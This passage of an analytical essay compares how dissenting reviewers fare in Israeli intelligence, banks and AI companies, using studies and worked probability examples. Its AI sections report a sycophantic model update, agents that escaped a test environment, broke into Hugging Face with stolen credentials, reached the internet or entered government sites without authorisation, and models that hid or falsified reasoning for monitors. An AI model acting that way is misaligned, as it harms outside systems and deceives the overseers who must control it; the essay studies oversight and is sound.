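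Israeli officers did not treat the warnings as disagreement, because they often had an explanation ready before they read one: Hamas was training for show, the people at the fence were farmers, the SIM cards had been switched on before. Barnea argues that the belief behind these explanations began with politicians, whom it suited, and only later spread to the army. A devil's advocate who challenges such a belief is challenging a policy as well as an assessment.

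The September notes seem to have achieved little. On the last night before the attack, the chief of staff, woken at 3:30 a.m., asked Aman to re-examine its information on the assumption that Hamas might want war after all. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The head of the control department says he had given senior leaders one sixteen days earlier. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have helped him, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded.

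### American alternative analysis

The United States has relied less on a single unit than on asking every analyst to consider alternatives. Its intelligence standards require analysts to examine other plausible hypotheses, and their training includes devil's advocacy and red teaming, in which analysts reason from the enemy's point of view. In 2011 the Director of National Intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, reasoning that warning was every analyst's responsibility. Hanauer and Connell complain that analysts receive little or no training in warning. Sharing the duty among all analysts avoids having an office that people have learned to ignore, but it may also mean that no one's failure to warn stands out.

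A 2017 RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce found that reports using structured techniques of this kind covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports. This does not establish that the reports were more accurate or that any official acted differently after reading one.

The CIA has a standing unit, the Red Cell, which it formed just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write provocative papers. The papers are meant to make readers consider something they had overlooked, so counting correct forecasts would be a poor test of the unit. A count of the assessments or decisions that changed after a Red Cell paper would be more useful, but none appears to be public.

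### Whether anyone fixes what a red team finds

Red teams that attack computer systems and AI models have an advantage over the control department. When a tester gets a model to give dangerous instructions, engineers can repeat the attack and check the result themselves, so they don't have to rely on the tester's reputation. A red team could therefore report a flaw in every model it tested without losing credibility, as long as the flaws were real and it said how serious each one was.

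Even a reproducible finding may not lead to a fix. AI developers often describe red-team tests when they release a model, but they do not routinely publish what share of the findings they fixed, how long the repairs took or how many serious flaws they knowingly left in place. Those figures would be easier to collect than evidence of a devil's advocate's influence. Developers would need to break them down by severity, because a company that fixed 95 trivial faults and left five dangerous ones could report a 95% fix rate.

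Even a good repair rate would reflect only part of a safety team's work. Engineers can patch a particular attack without delaying a launch by much, so they have little reason to resist. A judgement that the whole model is too dangerous to release is closer to what the Israeli officer said in September 2023. To act on it, leaders would have to give up a plan based on an inference they cannot check by rerunning a test.

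## Risk and compliance officers: persuasion and authority

The head of Israel's control department could write to every senior leader but could not make any of them act. A safety team in that position might reasonably want a veto, because a team that can stop a launch seems not to need to persuade anyone. Banks offer some evidence on whether that is true. A bank's risk managers check whether its traders and lenders are exposing it to losses it can't afford. Some can block a trade or a loan, while others can only advise.

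Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gave economists the standard terms for this difference. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions, which an adviser has when the person with the right to decide follows the advice. Advisers often have real authority without formal authority because the decision-maker is busy or knows less than they do.

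Suppose an executive studies one launch in five closely enough to reach an independent view and follows the safety team's advice on the rest. The team then has real authority over 80% of launches, though it has no formal authority. It loses that real authority if the executive concludes that it objects to everything and stops following its advice. A team with a veto can't lose its power this way. But it may still have little real authority if it depends on the product team for information about the model, because it then has no good basis for refusing that team's proposals.

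### A trader and an independent risk manager

Banks often try to make risk managers independent by giving them a separate chain of command and different pay from the traders they check. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) examines when this fails. In its model, a trader proposes one of two assets and a risk manager approves or rejects it, and nobody can overrule a rejection. The assets are worth the same on average, but one gains more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. Both the trader and the risk manager see the same evidence about which asset is likely to succeed. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she is tempted by the riskier asset even when the evidence favours the safer one.

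The risk manager also earns something when an approved asset succeeds, but each approval uses some of the bank's limited capacity for risk. He learns the cost of using that capacity only after the trader has chosen, and he approves if his expected reward is greater.

Suppose the evidence favours the safer asset and is right 70% of the time. The trader's bonus is 100 if the safer asset succeeds and 300 if the riskier one does. The risk manager earns 50 for either success, and his cost of approval is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He can expect to earn 35 from approving the safer asset and 15 from approving the riskier one, so he approves them 35% and 15% of the time, respectively.

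| Risk manager | Approves safer asset | Approves riskier asset | Trader's expected bonus, safer | Trader's expected bonus, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 70 | 90 |
| Independent | 35% | 15% | 24.5 | 13.5 |
| Rejects three-quarters of all proposals | 25% | 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Earns twice as much if the riskier asset succeeds | 35% | 30% | 24.5 | 27 |
| Accepts a favour worth 37.5 for approving the riskier asset | 35% | 52.5% | 24.5 | 27.6 |

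The trader proposes whichever asset offers her the higher expected bonus. Without a risk manager, she chooses the riskier one against the evidence. The independent risk manager changes her choice because he is more than twice as likely to approve the safer asset. She already knows the evidence and adjusts her proposal before he sees it, so he doesn't have to persuade her.

In general, the trader proposes the safer asset only if

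*q* × *A*ₛ × *B*ₛ > (1 − *q*) × *A*ᵣ × *B*ᵣ

where *q* is the accuracy of the evidence, *A* the probability of approval and *B* the bonus for success, with *s* for the safer asset and *r* for the riskier one. If the risk manager approves both assets equally often, the two approval rates cancel out and the trader chooses as if nobody were checking. Landier and colleagues do not discuss that case, but it follows from their condition and describes a routine objector with a veto. Such a team would block most launches without giving product teams any reason to propose safer ones.

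An independent risk manager can also fail to deter a trader whose incentives are too strong. If the trader's bonus for success with the riskier asset rises from 300 to 600, her expected bonus from proposing it rises to 27. That is more than the 24.5 she expects from the safer asset, so the same risk manager no longer deters her. Increasing the riskier asset's potential gain has a similar effect. A risk manager who shares in that gain becomes more lenient, which is the usual argument for paying risk managers differently from traders.

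The bank can respond by adding a charge for approving an asset that goes against the evidence. With an extra charge of 10, the risk manager who earns twice as much from the riskier asset would approve it only 20% of the time, and the trader would return to the safer one. Landier and colleagues prove that a large enough charge always works in their model. In practice, the bank has to know how much to charge, but market prices may understate the risk, and the evidence about an asset may be poor. Before the financial crisis, the Swiss bank UBS passed its low borrowing costs on to its businesses without adjusting for how risky each one's activities were.

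A trader may also offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as help getting a better-paid job on the trading side. Formal independence does little to prevent this. Stulz (2014) points out in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks* that a risk manager can report to a completely separate part of the bank and still hope to join the business he monitors. A safety researcher who wants to lead a product team would face the same conflict, even with a separate reporting line.

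### Competition to act first

A company may abandon a review that everyone believes is accurate. In *Competition Theory of Risk Management Failures*, Bouvard and Lee (2019) modelled firms that compete for the same trading opportunities. Each firm decides in advance whether to run risk checks. A firm that runs them learns whether a trade suits its other holdings, but the checks take time, and a faster rival may get the trade first.

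Suppose a trade earns a firm 30 if it suits the firm and loses 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. A firm that trades without checking earns 10 on average when it gets the trade. A firm that checks can refuse the bad trades, so it earns 15 on average when the opportunity is still there. The best choice depends on what its rivals do:

| Rivals | Chance of the trade without checking | Chance after checking | Expected profit without checking | Expected profit after checking |
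|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 90% | 70% | 9 | 10.5 |
| Do not check | 60% | 30% | 6 | 4.5 |

These figures are invented, but they follow the structure of the model. Each firm does best by copying its rivals. Each expects 10.5 if they all check and only 6 if they all stop, but once they have all stopped, no firm can gain by starting again alone.

Bouvard and Lee predict that such failures will be most common in booming markets, where firms compete on speed and gathering information about risk takes a long time. Requiring banks to hold more capital would not help, because it leaves the time pressure unchanged. They suggest that regulators set and supervise standards for risk checks, and that trading platforms build checks into their own procedures so that no firm loses its place by taking the time to do them.

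The evidence for this theory is circumstantial, and Bouvard and Lee know of no rigorous study that tests it directly. The theory also fits AI launches imperfectly, because a trader who arrives late gets nothing, while a company that releases its model a month after a competitor can still sell it. The theory is more useful as a warning about how to interpret a weakened safety review, since executives who shorten the review may think its findings are valuable but not worth the time.

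### Banks with powerful risk officers

The best-known evidence on whether powerful risk managers prevent losses comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each company and year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six measures into an index:

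- whether the company had a chief risk officer responsible for risk across the whole enterprise
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
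- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of measures that captures the most variation between companies, so researchers don't have to decide which measures matter most. The pay measure is weaker than it looks because companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. In the rest, they had to base the figure on another executive's pay.

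Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Over the full period from 1995 to 2010, the same rise was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method.

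By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so merely having one cannot explain the differences between companies at the height of the crisis. Companies with a higher index at first seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but this link largely disappeared after a fuller adjustment for company size.

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a more important job, in which case the officer's standing would not have caused the lower losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other companies did. This suggests that a lasting attitude to risk affects both how much risk a company takes and how strong its risk management is.

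To allow for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, and a rise in the index still preceded a fall in tail risk. But a company that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and cut its risks. They used further statistical tests to argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, but accepted that this explanation is very hard to rule out. Stulz is more sceptical. He thinks this kind of research shows that a bank that wants low risk can achieve it, but he doubts that paying the risk officer more would be enough.

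Other findings are mixed. According to Stulz, a study of 60 large banks by Lingel and Sheedy found that banks with higher-status risk officers had lower risk but did not perform better in the crisis. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that risk officers encouraged banks to hold more of the new, complex derivatives. Many risk officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which favoured these products. They also point to moral licensing, people's tendency to allow themselves more latitude after doing something responsible. A product team might similarly take less care once a safety team exists to catch its mistakes.

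Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce risk on average. The evidence on investing in skilled staff is more encouraging. Schneider, Strahan and Yang report in *Bank Stress Testing, Human Capital Investment, and Risk Management* that American banks sought more highly skilled staff before regulators tested whether they could survive a crisis, and after doing badly on such a test. The banks' exposure to market-wide risk then fell, but so did their profits. The tests also put direct pressure on banks to reduce risk, so the new staff may not account for all of the reduction.

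Low risk is also an imperfect sign that a bank listens to its risk managers. Part of their job is to help the bank take profitable risks, so a bank that followed excellent advice could become riskier. Ellul and Yerramilli's index doesn't record how often the risk officer objected or whether the officer could stop anything, so it can't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of power.

A study by Berg (2014), which Stulz summarises, comes closer to isolating the effect of oversight. It examined a bank that paid loan officers according to how much they lent. When risk managers monitored the lending decisions, the loans were less likely to default. But banks make thousands of similar loans and find out which borrowers fail to repay, so their risk managers can learn from mistakes much faster than an AI safety team can.

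### How risk managers gained and lost influence

Researchers who spent years inside banks found that formal position was a poor guide to influence. *How experts gain influence*, by Mikes, Hall and Millo, compares the risk management groups at two British banks, given the pseudonyms Saxon and Anglo. The groups had equal influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism.

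Mikes and colleagues attribute Saxon's success to four skills: finding new uses for its expertise, building tools that managers would use, working with others, and explaining technical findings in terms that decision-makers understood. Anglo's group was strong in only some of these. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), the same researchers' five-year study of two British banks, emphasizes toolmaking and personal connections to decision-makers. The comparison is useful because the two groups had roughly the same formal influence, but two banks are too few to show that these skills caused the difference.

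Saxon's risk group had not always been influential. Kaplan and Mikes (2016) report in *Risk Management* that the chief risk officer told them the group was "so independent as to be totally irrelevant" when the officer arrived. After the event, it would criticize what the business had done. Saxon later used two groups of risk managers, one independent and the other working alongside the business and advising on decisions as people made them.

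*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes how another bank, which it calls Fraser Bank, lost a whole team of critics. The team calculated economic capital, the money a bank needs to cover very large losses, and allocated it to the business units. In the mid-1990s, the team came to believe that some units were taking more risk than their allocations reflected, and proposed a new method. The unit with the fastest growth and the largest profit called its new allocation unacceptably high. Its experts attacked the method for being unlike anyone else's and accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. After two years of argument, the head and the team left.

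The problem they had identified remained, and senior planners worried that investors would notice. The bank then appointed a new head of economic capital, who had worked in the unit that defeated the previous head, and gave the most powerful units seats on a steering group. The new method was close to the industry average and raised every division's allocation, but none radically. It won unanimous support in November 2002. The bank had in effect accepted that the old allocations were too low, as the original team had probably been right to argue. The new team succeeded partly by involving the people it was trying to restrain, and partly by asking for smaller changes than the original team had.

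Good access to leaders did not guarantee quick action either. At a bank that Mikes calls Goethebank, the chief risk officer set the agenda for a monthly committee of the executive board. During the European insurance crisis of 2002, the risk team noticed that the insurance division's share portfolio was deteriorating. The bank acted only after the division's profits had suffered. Its leaders treated the team's figures as rough signs of a trend, so they may have heard the warning and thought it too uncertain to act on.

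A risk officer can also avoid conflict by defining the job narrowly. After another of the banks suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis, its director of risk methods told Mikes that avoiding a disaster means spending money while the danger is still uncertain. But the director had not even suggested this to the board, "because it's not my job". A third bank's chief risk officer took the opposite approach and, every morning at nine, studied a report on the bank's nine largest positions. The figures had not gone through the bank's usual checks, but they were available when the board needed them. By 2010 many people considered this officer a likely future chief executive.

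A broader survey, Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* (2008), found that risk officers gained influence in more than one way. Mikes interviewed chief risk officers and other senior risk staff at fifteen international banks just before the financial crisis. Eight of the chief risk officers took a large part in strategic decisions. Four of these had elaborate risk models built into how the bank judged performance, and the other four relied mainly on long experience of what could go wrong. Mikes concluded that regulators could give risk officers authority, but that the officers' influence on the business depended on the quality and credibility of their insights. These findings rest largely on the officers' own accounts of their influence.

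The clearest description of staff known for saying no concerns NASA, where many managers regarded risk management as the "business prevention department", according to Kaplan and Mikes. After the Jet Propulsion Laboratory lost two Mars missions in 1999, it hired the engineer Gentry Lee to change its approach. Lee had engineers list everything risky about a mission at the start, make a plan for each risk and track how those plans developed. The risk staff could influence whether a project went ahead, but Kaplan and Mikes attribute their success to technical knowledge, which let them challenge engineers on engineering questions. Lee believed he would never have received the authority or the resources without the earlier failures.

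*The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (2016) describes how two risk officers, one at the Canadian electricity company Hydro One and one at the toymaker LEGO, gained influence with much less formal power. They built informal networks of executives and business managers and ran discussions in which managers ranked the risks themselves. The results affected how the companies spent money. Kaplan and Mikes think this approach works best where a company faces many kinds of risk and no particular technical expertise is necessary. AI safety testing requires such expertise, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory is probably the better comparison.

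### A veto used on nearly everything

A team with a veto still has to persuade whoever can take the veto away. In the earlier example, where harm was 10 times as bad as a delay, launching everything was worse for the company than following the selective team but better than following the routine objector. Its executives would therefore want to keep the selective team's veto and abolish the routine objector's.

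If the harm were 50 times the loss from a delay, launching everything would lose 5,000 units and obeying the routine objector only 1,905, so even that team's veto would be well worth keeping. The two policies lose the same amount when the harm is about 19 times the loss from a delay. A team and an executive whose estimates of the harm fell on opposite sides of that point would disagree about whether to keep the veto, and giving the team formal power would not have settled their dispute.

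People who expect a refusal may also consult the team late or tell it less. Stulz warns that risk managers may learn of new risks too late if colleagues see them as police and keep information from them. He argues this but does not measure it. Saxon's early experience is consistent with his argument, but the problem there was the risk managers' distance from the business, and nobody reported that they had refused too much.

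Late consultation could make even a good team's objections less useful. Suppose a problem costs one unit to fix during development but three just before release, and the harm is still 10 units. The probability of danger needed to justify a delay then rises from 10% to 30%. An objection from the selective team puts the probability at 29.6%, so it would fall just short of justifying a delay.

The evidence that people bypass an overused veto is weaker. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €5 billion through unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, and the bank's inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee whose work supported his trading. This shows that insiders can get round a control, but there is no sign that frequent refusals were the reason in this case.

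Fraser Bank's team did leave after a long conflict with a powerful unit, but it had defended a single position rather than objecting to everything. The case is better evidence that a profitable unit can drive out well-founded criticism. Kaplan and Mikes also complain that surveys of risk management don't show how often risk staff have stopped a dangerous project. Without such counts, researchers can't compare teams that use a veto often with teams that use it rarely, so the idea that a team loses its veto by overusing it remains plausible but largely untested.

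## What happened to objections at AI companies

Researchers who study risk managers can compare dozens of banks, but the public record of objections at AI companies consists of a few episodes, most of them at OpenAI. These became public because something went wrong or someone involved spoke about them. Accounts of these episodes usually include the outcome of an objection, but seldom how often the same people had objected before.

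### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of why its reviewers let the update through.

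Expert testers on OpenAI's staff talk to each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' unfavorable impressions alone, but decided to launch it. The company later described the launch decision as "the wrong call".

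By this account, the decision-maker considered an objection and disagreed with it. The testers also lacked authority. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release, so a tester who had a bad feeling about a model's personality had no rule to support the objection.

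Signal dilution is harder to assess. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but its account does not cover what the testers thought of the other updates. If they had found most of those slightly off too, managers had some reason to discount the complaint.

OpenAI had more reason to doubt the favourable numbers than to doubt the testers. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so its automated tests would probably have looked good whether or not the model flattered people. Good results on those tests therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question of sycophancy. The user trial may even have been misleading, because OpenAI judged it by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating.

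Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers report that something feels off in 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. Their complaint raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 13.6%. If users like 95% of the faulty updates, because they enjoy flattery, but only 80% of the sound ones, then a trial in which users like the update raises the probability further, to 15.8%. A manager reassured by the trial would lower the estimate when it should rise.

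OpenAI could at least reverse the decision, because it had not published the model's weights, which it could not have taken back. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the release, and the full withdrawal took about a day.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. The new rule gives testers more authority but makes their false alarms more harmful, so managers have more reason to track how often a sound model feels off to testers.

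### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and obtain information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Over the next two months OpenAI twice paused part of its work.

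| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies sign a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that its model Astra may have Critical cybersecurity capability. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run. |
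| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms Astra's Critical rating. |
| 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning. |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training. OpenAI stops the run and later pauses other work on its most capable models. |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. |

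OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Immediately after the break-in, it had stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

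Before the September pause, an agent training on a search task found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because the first assumption had proved false, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI later said the pause ended on 1 October.

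Both pauses clearly followed measured events, but it is less certain that staff opinion had failed to persuade management before then. Showing that would require evidence that staff had asked for the same precautions earlier and that managers had refused. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and use of a model that involved tools. When it announced the wider monitoring, it did not say whether any reviewer had already asked for it.

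Nolan (2026) attributes steps by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training partly to growing concern among employees, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had led safety work. If Freedman is right, staff had influence partly because they could back their objections by resigning.

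By September it was even harder to separate the influences. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a pause coordinated with rival companies. By then there had been resignations, widely read warnings and several security incidents. OpenAI was also so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with that kind of shortage loses less by pausing training, although there is no direct evidence that this influenced Altman.

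Anthropic's response suggests that incidents do not automatically lead to a pause. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards described in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The two companies had different evidence. OpenAI's models had broken out of their environment, and one of its new models was close to a threshold in OpenAI's own policy.

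Managers find an incident such as a break-in persuasive because they can check it in the logs without trusting whoever reports it. The pauses that followed such incidents are therefore weak evidence of how managers had treated earlier warnings. An executive who had stopped listening to the safety team would respond to a break-in, but so would one who had listened and disagreed, or one who had thought the precautions too expensive until the damage occurred.

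The pauses also did not stop OpenAI from building stronger models. It told reporters it had begun training the successor to Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause. This may or may not have been the large run it had been holding back.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

One objection in September did change a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

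As with GPT-4o, the concern was about the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by a malicious user. But by then OpenAI had promised to block launches over such problems, and it had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Managers who had seen the results of excessive persistence would have understood the researchers' concern more easily than a report that a model felt slightly off.

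The delay is modest evidence that the researchers were not objecting routinely. OpenAI had released an earlier Astra model only weeks before. If the same researchers had approved that one, they were distinguishing between two versions of a model, which people who object routinely would rarely do. But they may have objected to the earlier release too and been overruled.

The timing also made this objection unusually easy to accept. Training of the most advanced models had already stopped, and AI executives, who were under pressure to take more responsibility for their products, were due to meet President Trump the next day. The delay therefore made OpenAI look careful, when in another month it would have been embarrassing.

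### Whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts.

The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The dispute is partly about whether people in that arrangement still count as a team. Constantin argued in the original article, published before OpenAI had commented, that no single team now had the whole picture.

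This was a reorganisation, and the reports do not connect it to any particular objection. It could still make objections less informative. Suppose three specialists each object to 80% of launches that are dangerous in their own area and 10% of launches that are safe in it. If they judge independently, at least one will object to 27% of launches that are safe in every area and 84% of launches that are dangerous in a single area. If 5% of launches are dangerous, an executive who hears only that "a safety lead objects" should put the probability of danger at 14%, about half the 29.6% after an objection from the selective team.

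Someone can prevent much of this loss by weighing the three opinions together before they reach the executive. Jain is in a position to do this, and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later suggests safety staff could still hold up a release under the new arrangement.

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, a safety team it had formed less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but Leike said it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

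Leike's complaint fits the explanation based on cost, since it concerns how the company chose to allocate its computing power. He did not suggest that managers had heard too many warnings from the team. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argues that resignations like Leike's are themselves alarms, because people who believe AI is deadly serious gave up perhaps the best place to make it safer. Giving up that position makes a resignation more credible than a memo, which requires little sacrifice from its author.

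Salib goes too far in concluding that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people leaving were deluded. An executive might accept the danger but think another research programme was a better use of the same computers. Salib considers whether people could reasonably disagree about the risk, but thinks it would have been wildly irresponsible to disband the team so soon, whatever OpenAI had learned.

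### Three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI had dismissed the three safety and alignment researchers the week before.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few public details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging service Signal. The dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company may already have been anxious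 about leaks.

The researchers deny wrongdoing and give a separate explanation for each case:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.
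- Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. The letter says that she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

All three also deny giving a journalist information about a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say the resulting article damaged their own efforts to limit such designs.

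Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while acting in good faith, especially if the company is still writing the rules, as the letter says it was during the METR investigation. The accounts conflict over motive. Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, and the company's statements are too brief for outsiders to judge.

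Neither side says the dismissals resulted from an objection to a particular launch, so the case is poor evidence on whether managers had discounted these researchers' warnings. It is relevant mainly for its effect on the people who remain. If they believe raising a concern could get them fired, they will probably keep some concerns to themselves, whether or not they are right.

Fear could make each remaining objection more convincing and still leave the company worse off. Suppose the selective team becomes afraid and withholds half of its objections to dangerous launches and 90% of its objections to safe ones, which it is usually less sure about. Out of 2,000 launches, it now objects to 40 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones. The probability that a launch it objects to is dangerous rises from 29.6% to 68%, but the probability that a launch it approves is dangerous also rises, from 1.2% to 3.1%.

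If a dangerous launch does 10 times as much harm as a delay, the company's losses rise from 470 units to 659 because 40 more dangerous launches go ahead.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its most capable models, and reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. In November OpenAI began embedded assessments with four outside organisations, which at least partly meets the first request. The claim that colleagues are afraid is based on the researchers' own account.

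### When staff doubt that any new model is safe

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

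Their concern rested partly on internal tests. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Several employees also thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. People who knew firsthand what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

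OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The employees were predicting that executives would put profit first. The models in question had not been released, so no override had happened yet.

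An executive should interpret this kind of concern differently from a specialist's objection to one model. Someone who thinks no powerful new model can be released safely will almost certainly oppose the next one whatever its test results, so their opposition provides little information about that model. But their general view may still be good evidence that dangerous models have become more common, in which case the executive should raise their estimate of the base rate.

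Suppose that staff concern persuades an executive to raise their estimate of the base rate from 5% to 20%. If the harm would be 10 times as bad as a delay, the executive should delay whenever the probability is above 10%, so delay is now the default. An objection from the selective team would raise the probability to 67%, and an approval would lower it to 5.3%. Only an approval would therefore change the decision, whereas at the old base rate only an objection would have.

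The selective team would also object more often, to 24% of launches instead of 13.5%, although its standards had not changed.

The number of worried people is a poor measure of how much their agreement should count. Suppose one employee's concern doubled the odds of danger. Ten employees who reached the same view from entirely separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1,024, raising a 5% probability to 98%. If all ten had read the same test report, their concerns together would only double the odds, raising the probability to 9.5%. Colleagues at one company share much of their evidence, so the correct probability is probably much closer to 9.5%.

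The same caution applies to the July letter, with 1,300 signatures, and to the Pacing the Frontier petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. An executive who believed that only a few people were worried can still learn otherwise from a large count, but may learn more from knowing who is worried. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If senior staff see more of the evidence, this pattern is a reason to take the concern seriously, but Marks was giving a personal impression, not a survey result.

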